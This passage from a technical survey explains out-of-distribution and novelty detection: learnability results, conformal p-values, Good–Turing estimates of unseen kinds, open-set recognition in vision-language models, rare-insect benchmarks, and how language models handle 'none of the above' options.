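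The assumption closest to practice is that a gap of at least τ separates known from unseen inputs, which formalizes far OOD. Under this assumption, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues succeeds in a closed and bounded space as the training set grows. In near OOD, known and unseen inputs may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave the theory of this case as an open question. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

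### Letting the sample size depend on the data

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that the definition above requires that, for a given accuracy, the same number of training examples be enough for every distribution. They call this uniform learnability. In the non-uniform version, the algorithm determines when to stop drawing known examples. It must eventually stop and still reach the required accuracy with the required probability, but the number of examples may depend on the unknown distribution.

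The difference matters when a gap τ separates known from unknown inputs. The detector can then safely accept every point within τ of a training example. Suppose inputs lie on a line, τ is 1 and the known class is spread evenly over a stretch of unknown length. If the stretch is 10 units long, 100 examples will almost certainly cover nearly all of it. If it is 10,000 units long, 100 examples cover at most 200 units, or 2%, and the detector rejects nearly every known input. No fixed number of examples works for every length, but an algorithm can keep adding training examples until it accepts nearly all of a fresh sample of known inputs.

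This procedure is a case of a more general one. The detector considers every situation that could have produced its training data and accepts an input only if it could not be unseen in any of them. It therefore never accepts an unseen input, provided that the assumptions are true. What remains to prove is that it eventually accepts most known inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri find that this depends on what else the designer can assume:

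| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable with a fixed sample size? | Learnable with a varying sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Gap of at least τ | Only if the extent of the known class has a known limit | Yes |
| Density of known or of unseen inputs changes gradually | Only if the extent of the known class has a known limit | Yes |
| Known inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
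| Convex region, and known inputs have a density | No, in two or more dimensions | Yes |

The third row is the most interesting for near OOD because it requires no fixed gap. If the density of unseen inputs is zero at a training example and can rise only gradually, few unseen inputs can be close to that example. Suppose the inputs lie in a plane and the density can rise by at most 1 per unit of distance. Within 0.1 of the example, the density is then at most 0.1 and the area is 0.031, so at most 0.3% of unseen inputs can be there.

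A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the detector can safely accept everything between known examples. But suppose 99% of the known inputs lie on the edge of a disc. A polygon formed by joining a finite number of points on the edge touches it only at those points, so the detector rejects at least 99% of known inputs. Requiring the known inputs to have a probability density rules this out, because the edge has no area and would therefore have no probability.

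The result in the first row strengthens the earlier negative results because it holds for any family of classifiers. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that if the lack of overlap is the only assumption, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below u(1 − u), where u is the fraction of inputs that are unseen. If 10% of inputs are unseen, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

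They suggest that real data may have properties like those in the table, which would help explain why detectors do reasonably well in practice. The designer must know τ, or the limit on how fast the density can change, before training begins. These are facts about unseen classes or about their relation to known ones. When Li and colleagues' three-class network placed dogs among the cats, its feature space had no gap for such a proof to use.

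### Guaranteed limits on false alarms

A weaker guarantee needs no assumption about unseen inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a procedure that turns any novelty score into a test:

1. Train the detector on some of the known inputs and hold back n others for calibration.
2. Compute the novelty scores of the calibration inputs.
3. For a new input, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as its own.
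4. Compute p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1), and flag the input if p is at or below a chosen level.

If three of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as a new input's score, the input's p-value is (3 + 1)/100, or 0.04, and a detector that flags at 0.05 would flag it. A known input's score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, leaving ties aside, so it has exactly a 5% chance of landing in the top five and being wrongly flagged. This holds for any network and any score.

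The argument does not involve unseen inputs, so it gives no limit on how many of them the detector misses. A detector that scores inputs at random also has a false alarm rate of 5%, but it catches only 5% of unseen inputs.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, about 9% of calibration sets produce a detector whose actual false alarm rate is above 8%. A company with only one calibration set can't tell whether its set is one of these. Bates and colleagues therefore construct adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though the stricter test sometimes catches fewer outliers.

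Testing many inputs creates another problem because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, can test whether a batch contains any outliers. With a nominal error rate of 5% and three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, it falsely flags about 20.5% of clean batches when both sets are large.

Another standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of flags that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that it remains valid on average. To keep that share to 10% among 10,000 inputs, it flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.1 × k/10,000. Suppose 100 of the inputs are unseen. With 99 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.01, so at least 1,000 inputs would need that p-value for the procedure to flag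 any. Only about 99 known inputs and at most 100 unseen ones will have it, so the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing. Even with a perfect score, flagging the 100 unseen inputs would require roughly 1,000 calibration scores.

### What unlabelled test inputs add

A detector can do more if it sees a large batch of inputs from the place where it works, even without labels. Suppose 1% of known pictures fall in some region of feature space, but 6% of the pictures in the new batch do. If the known classes still look as they did in training, known pictures in that region can make up at most 1% of the batch. At least five out of six pictures there must therefore come from somewhere else. In general,

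share of unseen inputs in a region ≥ 1 − (known inputs' rate in the region) / (batch's rate in the region)

This needs no assumption about what the unseen class looks like, and it justifies rejecting everything in the region. It doesn't help with a single raccoon, which barely changes the rate in any region. The guarantee is also weak where known pictures are common. Suppose rabbits make up 5% of the batch and all fall in a region that contains a third of known pictures. The batch's rate there rises only from 33.3% to 36.7%, so the formula guarantees only that at least 9% of the pictures in the region are unseen. And if the known classes have changed their appearance, the excess may consist of known animals that look different, such as dogs in raincoats.

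Another kind of guarantee is that any label the system gives is correct. Suppose some weight limit correctly separates cats from dogs, the heaviest training cat weighs 5 kg and the lightest training dog weighs 8 kg. Every limit between 5 and 8 kg fits the training data. A system that answers only when all these limits agree will label a 3 kg animal "cat" and a 12 kg animal "dog", and will reject a 6 kg animal. Its answers are right whatever mix of cats and dogs arrives. How often it rejects can be measured on unlabelled test inputs.

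In testable learning with distribution shift, the algorithm examines a whole batch of unlabelled inputs and either refuses them all or returns a classifier with a guaranteed low error on them. To prevent it from refusing every batch, it must, with high probability, accept a batch drawn from the training distribution.

Both guarantees on labels assume that some rule in the family is right, or nearly right, for the new inputs. A 12 kg raccoon breaks this assumption, because all the weight limits classify it as a dog. These methods can therefore protect against covariate shift, but not against a class outside the system's hypothesis space.

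### Estimating how often new kinds appear

We can use the number of kinds seen only once to estimate how often new kinds will appear. Suppose a shelter has admitted 100 animals of 13 kinds in random order: 60 dogs, 24 cats, four rabbits, two ferrets, two parrots and one animal of each of eight other kinds.

Any of the 100 could then have been the last to arrive. The last animal was of a new kind, compared with the 99 before it, exactly when its kind appears once in the whole list. Eight of the 100 animals fit that description, so the chance that the last arrival was new is 8/100. One more arrival changes little, so 0.08 is also a reasonable estimate for the next animal. In general,

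estimated probability of a new kind next = M₁ / n

where M₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. The quantity it estimates, the total probability of all kinds not yet seen, is the missing mass, which researchers also use to explain some of the false statements that language models make.

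By the same reasoning, the kinds seen exactly k times have an estimated total probability of (k + 1) × M_(k+1) / n. Two kinds have appeared twice at the shelter, so the eight kinds seen once have an estimated total probability of 2 × 2/100, or 4%. They made up 8% of the arrivals, but partly by luck, since other rare kinds could have appeared instead.

The estimate can be made without knowing what the possible kinds are or how many there are. In the special case of repeated draws from one population, it gives a probability for the catch-all, the proposition that none of the hypotheses described so far is true. It also supplies the u that an ordinary classifier lacks. If u is 8%, a softmax output of 95% for dog becomes 0.92 × 0.95, or 87%, which is still above the 80% threshold in the earlier example of Chow's rule.

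The derivation assumes exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the observations, past and future, are equally probable. Suppose a nearby zoo closes, the shelter starts taking in its animals, and the next ten arrivals are each of a different new kind. Before they arrive, the estimate is 0.08, and the first 100 admissions contain no evidence of the coming change. Afterward, the estimate is still only 18/110, or 0.16, although the last ten arrivals were all new kinds.

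A training set assembled by class also breaks the assumption. If a designer collects 500 pictures of each of ten classes, no class appears only once, so the estimate is zero. That zero results from how the designer collected the pictures and is no evidence about what the system will meet. The count has to come from a random sample of real inputs, and someone has to identify the kinds in it.

### Prediction sets with a place for new labels

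Conformal prediction applies the ranking argument to labels. It computes a p-value for each label and returns the set of labels whose p-values exceed a threshold, which is chosen so that the set contains the right label with a given probability, such as 90%. The set can only contain labels that have already appeared, so if half of all inputs have new labels, it contains the right one at most half the time.

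Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, add a "joker" that stands for every label not yet seen. Their method tests the hypothesis that the new input has a new label, and leaves the joker out of the prediction set only if the p-value is small enough. If the test doesn't use the input's features, the p-value is (M₁ + 1) / (n + 1), which is nearly the Good–Turing estimate. For the shelter it is 9/101, or about 0.089, so with a cut-off of 0.05 the joker goes into every prediction set.

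Taking the input into account makes the test more useful. A score measures how much each picture resembles the kinds that have appeared at least twice, and the test counts only those of the eight once-seen animals that score at least as high as the new picture. If two do, p is 3/101, or about 0.03, and the method leaves out the joker. If all eight do, p is still 0.089 and the joker stays.

Unlike the p-values of Bates and colleagues, this test limits missed novelties, but only as a share of all inputs. With a cut-off of 0.05, at most 5% of all inputs have a new label and a set without a joker. If only 3% of inputs have new labels, the method could miss every one of them and stay within the limit.

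Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, using between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled pictures. For the celebrities, they aimed to include the right answer 80% of the time, counting "new face" as the right answer for anyone not in the labelled pictures. Their method reached this target at every sample size, while standard conformal prediction fell short with fewer pictures when unfamiliar faces were common. The method divides its permitted errors between the tests for novelty and the choice among known labels, and the researchers used the data to choose the division. Strictly, this invalidates the proof, although the results held up. The proof also assumes exchangeability, so it would not apply if the mix of cases changed over time.

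### Betting on kinds that nobody has named

Good–Turing estimates a frequency, whereas probabilities in subjective expected utility theory describe a person's willingness to bet. This is a problem when the person has no concept of what might turn up. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) solves it by describing bets without naming the kinds. Someone who has never heard of a pangolin can't bet on seeing one, but can still bet that the third animal will be of a new kind, or that the fourth will be of the same kind as the second.

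Such bets depend only on which draws produce the same kind. For three draws, one possibility is that the first two match and the third is new. Another is that the first is unlike the other two, which match. If each draw happens in the same way, a person has no reason to prefer a bet on one of these to a bet on the other. Schipper requires this indifference whenever two patterns have the same number of kinds seen once, twice and so on. He also requires that:

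- the person rules out no pattern in advance;
- the probability of a known kind depends only on how often it has appeared and on the number of draws;
- the probability of a new kind depends only on how many kinds have appeared and on the number of draws.

For someone who maximises expected utility, these conditions hold exactly when the person's beliefs follow a rule that statisticians already knew. After T draws that have produced k kinds,

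probability of a new kind = (a × k + θ) / (T + θ)

probability of a kind seen m times = (m − a) / (T + θ)

The number θ reflects how strongly the person expects novelty at the start. The number a, which is at least 0 and below 1, reflects how much each discovery raises the expectation of more. Both can be worked out from how the person values bets. Suppose a is 0, which is the simpler case, and one animal has arrived. The person is offered a bet that pays $1 if the second animal is of a new kind. If the person is neutral towards risk and values the bet at z dollars, θ is z/(1 − z). A value of 50 cents gives θ = 1, and 80 cents gives θ = 4.

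For the shelter's 100 animals of 13 kinds, a = 0 and θ = 1 give a probability of 1/101, or about 1%, that the next animal is of a new kind. De Morgan proposed this rule in 1838. With a = 0.5 and the same θ, the probability is 7.5/101, or 7.4%, close to the Good–Turing figure. A person using either setting is coherent by Schipper's conditions, so coherent people can still disagree widely about how often new kinds will appear.

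Unlike Good–Turing, the rule also gives no special weight to the eight kinds seen only once, provided a and θ are already fixed. If the same 13 kinds had each appeared seven or eight times, the second person would still give a new kind a probability of 7.4%, while the Good–Turing estimate would fall to zero.

When a new kind appears, the probabilities of the old kinds shrink in proportion, so the ratios between them stay fixed. In the example, the ratio of dogs to cats is (60 − a) to (24 − a) both before and after the discovery. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism. Schipper shows that the full set of conditions guarantees it, but that indifference between patterns alone does not.

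Schipper's main example is a researcher or funding agency wondering whether the next project will produce something truly new. Assuming symmetry between patterns is reasonable if every project comes about in a similar way. An invention that changes how people do research breaks that symmetry, as the zoo's closing does in the shelter example. He also notes that the beliefs in his model concern only whether something new occurs, not what it is like, so no discovery can overturn them.

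## What counts as unseen for web-trained models

The shelter has a list of the kinds of animal it has admitted, but outsiders usually have no list of what appears in the web pictures used to train a model.

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with captions. It turns each picture and each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embedding of a picture close to that of its caption. To classify a picture, a user supplies any list of names, and the model returns the name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example. "Unseen" can mean several things for such a model, because users can change the list without retraining it and its training data already includes most common objects.

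### Four senses of "unseen"

So far, an unseen class has been one that is absent from both the list of answers and the training labels. A web-trained model goes through general pretraining and is sometimes then fine-tuned for a particular task. A class can be missing from the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, the list of answers, or human knowledge altogether.

Suppose a light trap in Panama photographs a moth. An entomologist described its species in 1910 from a museum specimen, but nobody has put a photograph of the species online. Researchers fine-tune a model on thousands of unlabelled pictures from their traps, some of which show this species. They then have the model choose from the names of the 600 most common moth species in the region.

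| Absent from | The moth in the photograph | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The label list | Its name is not among the 600 | Unseen |
| Fine-tuning | The trap pictures include it, without its name | Seen |
| Pretraining | The web had no picture of it | Unseen |
| Human knowledge | Science has known it since 1910 | Seen |

Adding the name to the list would reverse the first verdict without changing the model. An undescribed species could get the opposite verdicts in the last two rows if, for example, a hiker had posted a photograph of it captioned "moth on my window".

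Such gaps are common among insects. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 86% of land species have no scientific description. Only 65% of the more than two million described species have a record in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a shared database. Many classifiers also use regional checklists, which leave out species that are well documented elsewhere.

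In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe how fine-tuning a model on pictures whose names are missing from its list of classes can make it worse at recognising them. The usual methods for training without human labels give each picture the most similar name on the list, then train on the most confident of these guesses. Some pictures from omitted classes therefore get the names of listed ones, and training reinforces the mistake. When researchers later add the missing names, the model still tends to choose the old ones. Qin and colleagues instead group the pictures into twice as many clusters as there are names and train on the unnamed clusters too. On a collection of textures, their method was 10 percentage points more accurate on omitted classes than the best earlier method.

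### How a vision-language model rejects a picture

A shelter could give a web-trained model the list {cat, dog} and a photograph of a rabbit. The similarities below are invented.

1. **Compare the picture with each name.** The similarity is 0.22 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog".
2. **Apply softmax.** CLIP first multiplies the similarities by about 100, which gives 22 and 20. The probability of "cat" is then 88%.
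3. **Apply a threshold.** If the model must be at least 80% confident to answer, it calls the rabbit a cat.
4. **Add negative labels.** These are extra entries that stand for no class of interest, such as the random string "braxl". If its similarity to the picture is 0.23, it gets 70.5% of the probability and "cat" drops to 26%, so the model rejects the picture.

The model may have been trained on thousands of rabbit images, and it would probably choose "rabbit" if that name were on the list. But softmax divides all the probability among the listed names, as in an ordinary classifier. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the list of queries makes the model closed-set, however broad its pretraining was.

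Six models each classified 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice, once with all 1,000 names on the list and once with the correct name removed, so that any answer the second time was an error. The researchers then looked for a threshold that would keep the correct answers from the first round and reject the errors from the second.

With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, only 46% to 58% of the accepted answers were right, even with each model's best confidence measure. Of all answers, accepted or not, 38% to 44% were right. CLIP accepted its answers for about 69% of the pictures whose correct name was missing from the list, and LanguageBind, the best model, did so for about 53%. With a stricter threshold, at which 95% of accepted answers were right, no model kept more than about 11% of its correct answers. The test is hard because ImageNet contains many similar categories. If the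 name of one dog breed is missing, the names of similar breeds are still on the list.

Negative labels reduce the errors, but they also reduce correct answers. Adding 2,500 random strings to the list of the model ImageBind cut its errors on pictures whose names were missing from it from 50,000 to 22,872, but its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. On some models, the strings mainly caught pictures the models had labeled with low confidence, which a threshold could have rejected anyway. Miller and colleagues also tried random embeddings in place of strings. In Detic, a model that finds and names objects within a picture, 100 of these removed all 495,200 errors, but correct detections fell from 14,670 to 371.

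Listing every noun in the language would not solve the problem. When Miller and colleagues lengthened the list with categories moderately related to those in ImageNet, both accuracy and the detection of objects whose names were not on the list got worse. Each added name is another that may happen to match a picture more closely than the right one. A list of every noun would also omit things that have not been named yet, such as an undescribed species of moth.

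### Unusual concepts and newer models

A longer list cannot help if the model does not recognise the concept. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) measures this with OODConceptBench, a benchmark of 560 concept phrases in seven categories, such as fictional things, culturally specific things, fine textures and things that change over time. Some categories, such as unusual viewpoints, are closer to covariate shift than to new classes.

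Luo and colleagues collected pictures through web search and image generators. They used a version of CLIP to remove pictures similar to common ImageNet categories or to a set of rarer ones, which left 30,752. They then used the same model to select a harder set, the 14,285 pictures least similar to their own phrases.

Each of 37 models then compared every picture with its assigned phrase. A picture counted as recognised if the similarity was above that model's threshold. To set each threshold, Luo and colleagues recorded the highest similarity to any phrase for each of 2,000 ordinary pictures, including handwritten digits and pets. They chose a threshold that about 5% of these pictures exceeded, using the same ranking argument as conformal p-values.

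| Release year | Models | Recognised, full set | Recognised, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| 2022 | 9 | 73.6% | 48.4% |
| 2023 | 16 | 62.9% | 41.1% |
| 2024 | 3 | 74.6% | 51.4% |
| 2025 | 4 | 72.5% | 52.4% |

Later models were not always better. The best of the 37 models, from 2023, recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the harder one. It is larger than the 2025 models, but two other 2023 models of the same nominal size as the 2025 models also beat them on the harder set. Between 2024 and 2025, recognition fell in five of the seven categories on both sets. On the full set, recognition of culturally specific concepts was almost 12 points lower in 2025 than in 2021.

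The averages by year are a rough guide, because the groups contain different kinds of model. The 2023 group includes two models trained on far less data, which recognised 0.5% and 10.6% of the harder set. Without them, the group's average on that set would be about 46%, only slightly below 2022. The 2021 average is low partly because all five models in that group are versions of CLIP, and one of them was used to choose the harder pictures.

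OODConceptBench defines a concept as out-of-distribution for a model whenever the model fails to recognise it, so the test does not require knowledge of the model's pretraining data. But a failure does not show whether the concept was absent from pretraining or was present and learned badly. Some failures may also come from pictures that do not show what their phrase describes, and selecting the pairs with the lowest similarity would tend to keep such mismatches. More than half of the full set came from image generators, which suggests that many of the concepts were in some training data. The main test also measures only recognition, not whether a model would notice that a picture fits none of its phrases.

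### Frontier models and rare insects

For *TerraIncognita*, Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues (2025) photographed insects that were unlikely to be in models' training data. They used 237 pictures of 100 rare or possibly undescribed species, most from light traps in Central and South America. For comparison, they added 200 pictures of 100 known species from iNaturalist, a public website for wildlife photographs. They asked 12 general-purpose models, current in early 2025, for each insect's order, family, genus and species, and told them to answer "Unknown" where they were uncertain.

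The right response for the rare insects was usually "Unknown" at the species level, while any species name counted as right for the known insects.

| Model | Right response, known insects | Right response, rare insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.0% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 31.5% | 80.2% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 5.0% | 87.8% |
| Grok 2 Vision | 1.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 87.8% |

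The last three models share the highest score on rare insects, 87.8%, but they almost never named a species when shown a known insect, and Claude 3 Opus never did. Their identical scores suggest that a model would get 87.8% by always answering "Unknown". A high score in the last column is therefore not evidence that a model can tell rare insects from known ones.

GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the known insects, but its F-measure for naming the right one was zero, and no model scored above 3%. Declining to answer would usually have been better for known insects too. If a model cannot identify species in its training data, its uncertainty about a species is weak evidence of whether that species is new to it.

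Chiranjeevi and colleagues use "novel" for species with few or no labelled pictures in the training data, without claiming that the species are new to science. Taking new photographs makes it likely that the models were not trained on those particular pictures. The species could still have appeared in the pretraining data, because other people may have posted pictures of them, with or without the right name.

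### Moths that resemble known moths

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's pretraining data can still train their own detector and choose what to leave out of its training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues did this with a safety classifier in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026). They found that adding a familiarity check raised the classifier's recall from 39% to 45% on kinds of failure left out of its training.

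Chen and colleagues did the same with moths. In the Central American part of their benchmark, a classifier learns 636 species and then has to reject pictures from three groups:

- **Local moths**, 1,724 species from the same region and its surroundings, which stand in for undiscovered species and often belong to the same genus as a known one.
- **Non-local moths**, 4,662 species found in Australia, which stand in for invasive species.
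- **Non-moths**, mostly other insects.

The benchmark also includes pictures of another 4,000 species as sample outliers. Chen and colleagues tested 38 methods across three regions and found that simple scores such as the maximum softmax probability were still hard to beat.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *CUBE* that a single "unknown" class is a poor fit for this problem, because an unseen moth may closely resemble one known species and have little in common with the rest. Their method gives each known species its own "exit", a second logit that competes with the species' ordinary one. A softmax over the two logits gives the probability of the exit.

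Training on a picture of a known species lowers that species' exit logit, while training on an outlier raises the exit logits of the few known species it most resembles. If a moth has a logit of 5 for a species, an exit logit of 3 for that species gives a 12% chance that the moth is an unlisted lookalike, and an exit logit of 6 gives a 73% chance. CUBE also stores the average features of each outlier species. A new picture counts as more novel if its features are closer to one of these averages than to the average for the species the classifier has chosen.

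| AUROC | Local moths | Non-local moths | Non-moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, corrected for feature length | 0.880 | 0.887 | 0.974 |
| Plain classifier in Tan and colleagues' system | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| CUBE | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
| CUBE with location | 0.960 | 0.997 | 0.995 |

Local moths were the hardest group for every method in the table. About two-thirds of CUBE's gain over the plain classifier on this group came from training on the outliers, before the separate exits were added. Knowing where a picture was taken helped most with the Australian moths, but it may not help as much with real invasions, because an invasive moth in Panama would have Panamanian coordinates instead of the Australian ones in the benchmark.

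CUBE also uses BioCLIP, a vision-language model trained on a wide range of species, to check whether its answers are plausible. BioCLIP's pretraining data may have included some of the supposedly unseen moths. Any such overlap probably had little effect on the result for local moths, because adding BioCLIP's check to the novelty score did not improve it.

The most realistic test uses 197 pictures that Chen and colleagues collected on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They show 133 species outside the training list. Of these, 59 are probably unknown to science, because their DNA differs from the closest match in a reference database by more than 1.5%, a common threshold for separating similar species. The DNA comparison is direct evidence that a species is new to science, and it does not depend on any model's pretraining data.

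On these pictures CUBE had an AUROC of 0.961 and an FPR95 of 16%, while a simpler method that also trains on the outliers had an FPR95 of 23%. Adding location made CUBE slightly worse. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the benchmark's 18,163 known test pictures, CUBE would flag about 165 of the 197 and raise about 900 false alarms, so about 15% of its flags would be right. The island pictures come from a different source than the known ones, which may have made them easier to flag. Tan and colleagues report one result for all 133 species, so it is unclear how well CUBE detects the 59 that are probably new to science.

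## "None of the above" in language models

Chiranjeevi and colleagues told language models to answer "Unknown" when uncertain about an insect's species. A model could give that answer because it cannot choose between species it has learned, or because it has evidence that the insect is none of them. Only in the second case has it detected that the correct answer is outside the set it learned.

Multiple-choice questions make the difference easier to test, because the researcher controls the list. Suppose a quiz asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. Two players assign these probabilities:

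| | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| Ben | 2% | 1% | 1% | 96% |

Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 80%, neither player picks a city, Ann because she does not know which option is right and Ben because he is nearly sure that none is. If the only other reply the quiz allows is "I abstain", their answers are identical. Their answers would probably differ if Canberra replaced Perth, because Ben would then pick a city and Ann might well still abstain.

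Abstention rates have the same ambiguity. A model that abstains on 60% of all questions, regardless of the options, scores 60% on a test where every right answer is missing. So does a model that abstains only when the right answer is missing, and does so in 60% of those cases. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to ask the questions with the right answer present. Even then, a higher abstention rate when the right answer is missing doesn't prove that the model has rejected all the remaining options. It may just be as undecided as Ann once the option it favoured is gone.

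### Replacing the right answer

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on suitable questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. "None of the above" replaced the right answer in one version of each question and a wrong answer in another.

The models rarely chose "None of the above" when it was wrong and scored about as well as on the original questions, but their accuracy typically fell by 30% to 50% when it was right. DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%.

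Some of the drop may come from questions where another option is defensible once the right answer is removed. For example, if "a fetus" is removed from a question about an unborn animal, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to exclude questions like this. Its judgements matched human ones on only 72.4% of a sample of 200, so a fair number of these questions probably remained.

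Accuracy fell least in mathematics. The breakdown by subject shows a drop of 18% in college mathematics and 66% in business ethics, though the abstract gives smaller drops of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematical problem and then find that it is not on the list. In business ethics it has to compare the options, and one of them will always look best.

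A model that calculates the right answer does not always choose the right option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave five models 300 school mathematics problems. Each problem offered four wrong numbers and the option "Something else", which was always right. People then checked every step of the models' working.

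| Model | Working correct | Chose "Something else" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Llama 3 8B usually worked out the right number and then picked a different one from the list. Song and colleagues saw models recalculate repeatedly to make their result fit a listed option. GPT-4o, by contrast, chose "Something else" more often than it reasoned correctly, because a miscalculated number is also usually absent from the list. A model can therefore be right to choose "none of the above" even when its calculation is wrong.

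Training on such questions helps overall, but it makes the model less accurate when one of the listed answers is right. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of right and wrong responses to questions with and without a right answer on the list. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was right, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The average of the two rose by about 10 points, so the model had become better at judging when to choose the option, but it also chose it more often whether or not it was right.

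### Paired questions about the Arctic

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ArcticAbstain, a test that compares how often models abstain when the right answer is among the options and when it is missing, a comparison that a raw abstention rate lacks. The test turns 194 findings from research papers on the Arctic into questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". Each question has two versions, one with the right answer and one with another wrong answer in its place. Eight models answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort, which lets a model reason at length before it replies.

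| Model | Abstains, right answer present | Abstains, right answer missing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | +11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | +2.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | +1.9 |
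| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | +1.5 |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by 5.05 points on average. Every model abstained more often, as expected, but only the changes for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 remained statistically significant after Wilcox and colleagues corrected for running eight tests. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on half of the questions with a missing answer, but it also abstained on nearly as many of the others, so its abstentions are weak evidence that it noticed when the answer was missing.

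With the right option present, ChatGPT Astra chose it on about 34% of questions and chose a wrong one on 3%. With the right option missing, it chose a wrong one on 26%. These figures imply that removing the right option turned about 11 of the 34 points of right answers into abstentions and 23 into wrong choices. Lucky guesses cannot explain much of this shift, because guessing among four options produces about three wrong answers for every right one, and ChatGPT Astra chose few wrong options when the right one was present. It may have recalled some findings only roughly and chosen the closest option.

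For ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, guessing is a more likely explanation. It answered almost every question and got just under 58% right, so many of its right answers were probably lucky. A model that is guessing cannot detect that the right answer is missing from the options.

Language models wrote and checked all the questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some of the supposedly wrong options may be right. The fifth option, "I abstain from answering", also suits both Ann and Ben, so we can't tell why a model chose it.

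### Missing legal holdings

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions about legal citations. When American judges cite an earlier case, they often add its holding, meaning what the case decided, in brackets. Each CaseHOLD question hides the holding and asks the model to pick it from five options. Demir added a sixth option that gives a reason for abstaining, namely that none of the listed holdings is the one the court cited. In 1,670 questions, he also replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

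He compared six generative models, which reply in text, with four decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option. The table shows how often some of these models picked a holding when none was correct, and how often they chose "none" when the correct holding was listed.

| Model | Picked a wrong holding when none was right | Chose "none" when one was right |
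|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 21.8% | 58.1% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Demir used in a separate training experiment, has the lowest figure in the middle column because it answers "none" to most questions of either kind. The middle column alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

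Jev, the most cautious of the ten models in the main comparison, is a milder case. Its probability of "none" separates items with a right holding from items without one with an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.89 for pplx-decider. Pplx-decider is therefore better at telling the two kinds of item apart, but it picks a wrong holding almost twice as often because its default threshold for "none" is higher. A user can lower that threshold. With the threshold set to give a false abstention rate of 4.2%, the same as Gemini's, pplx-decider would pick a wrong holding in 42.3% of the items where none is right.

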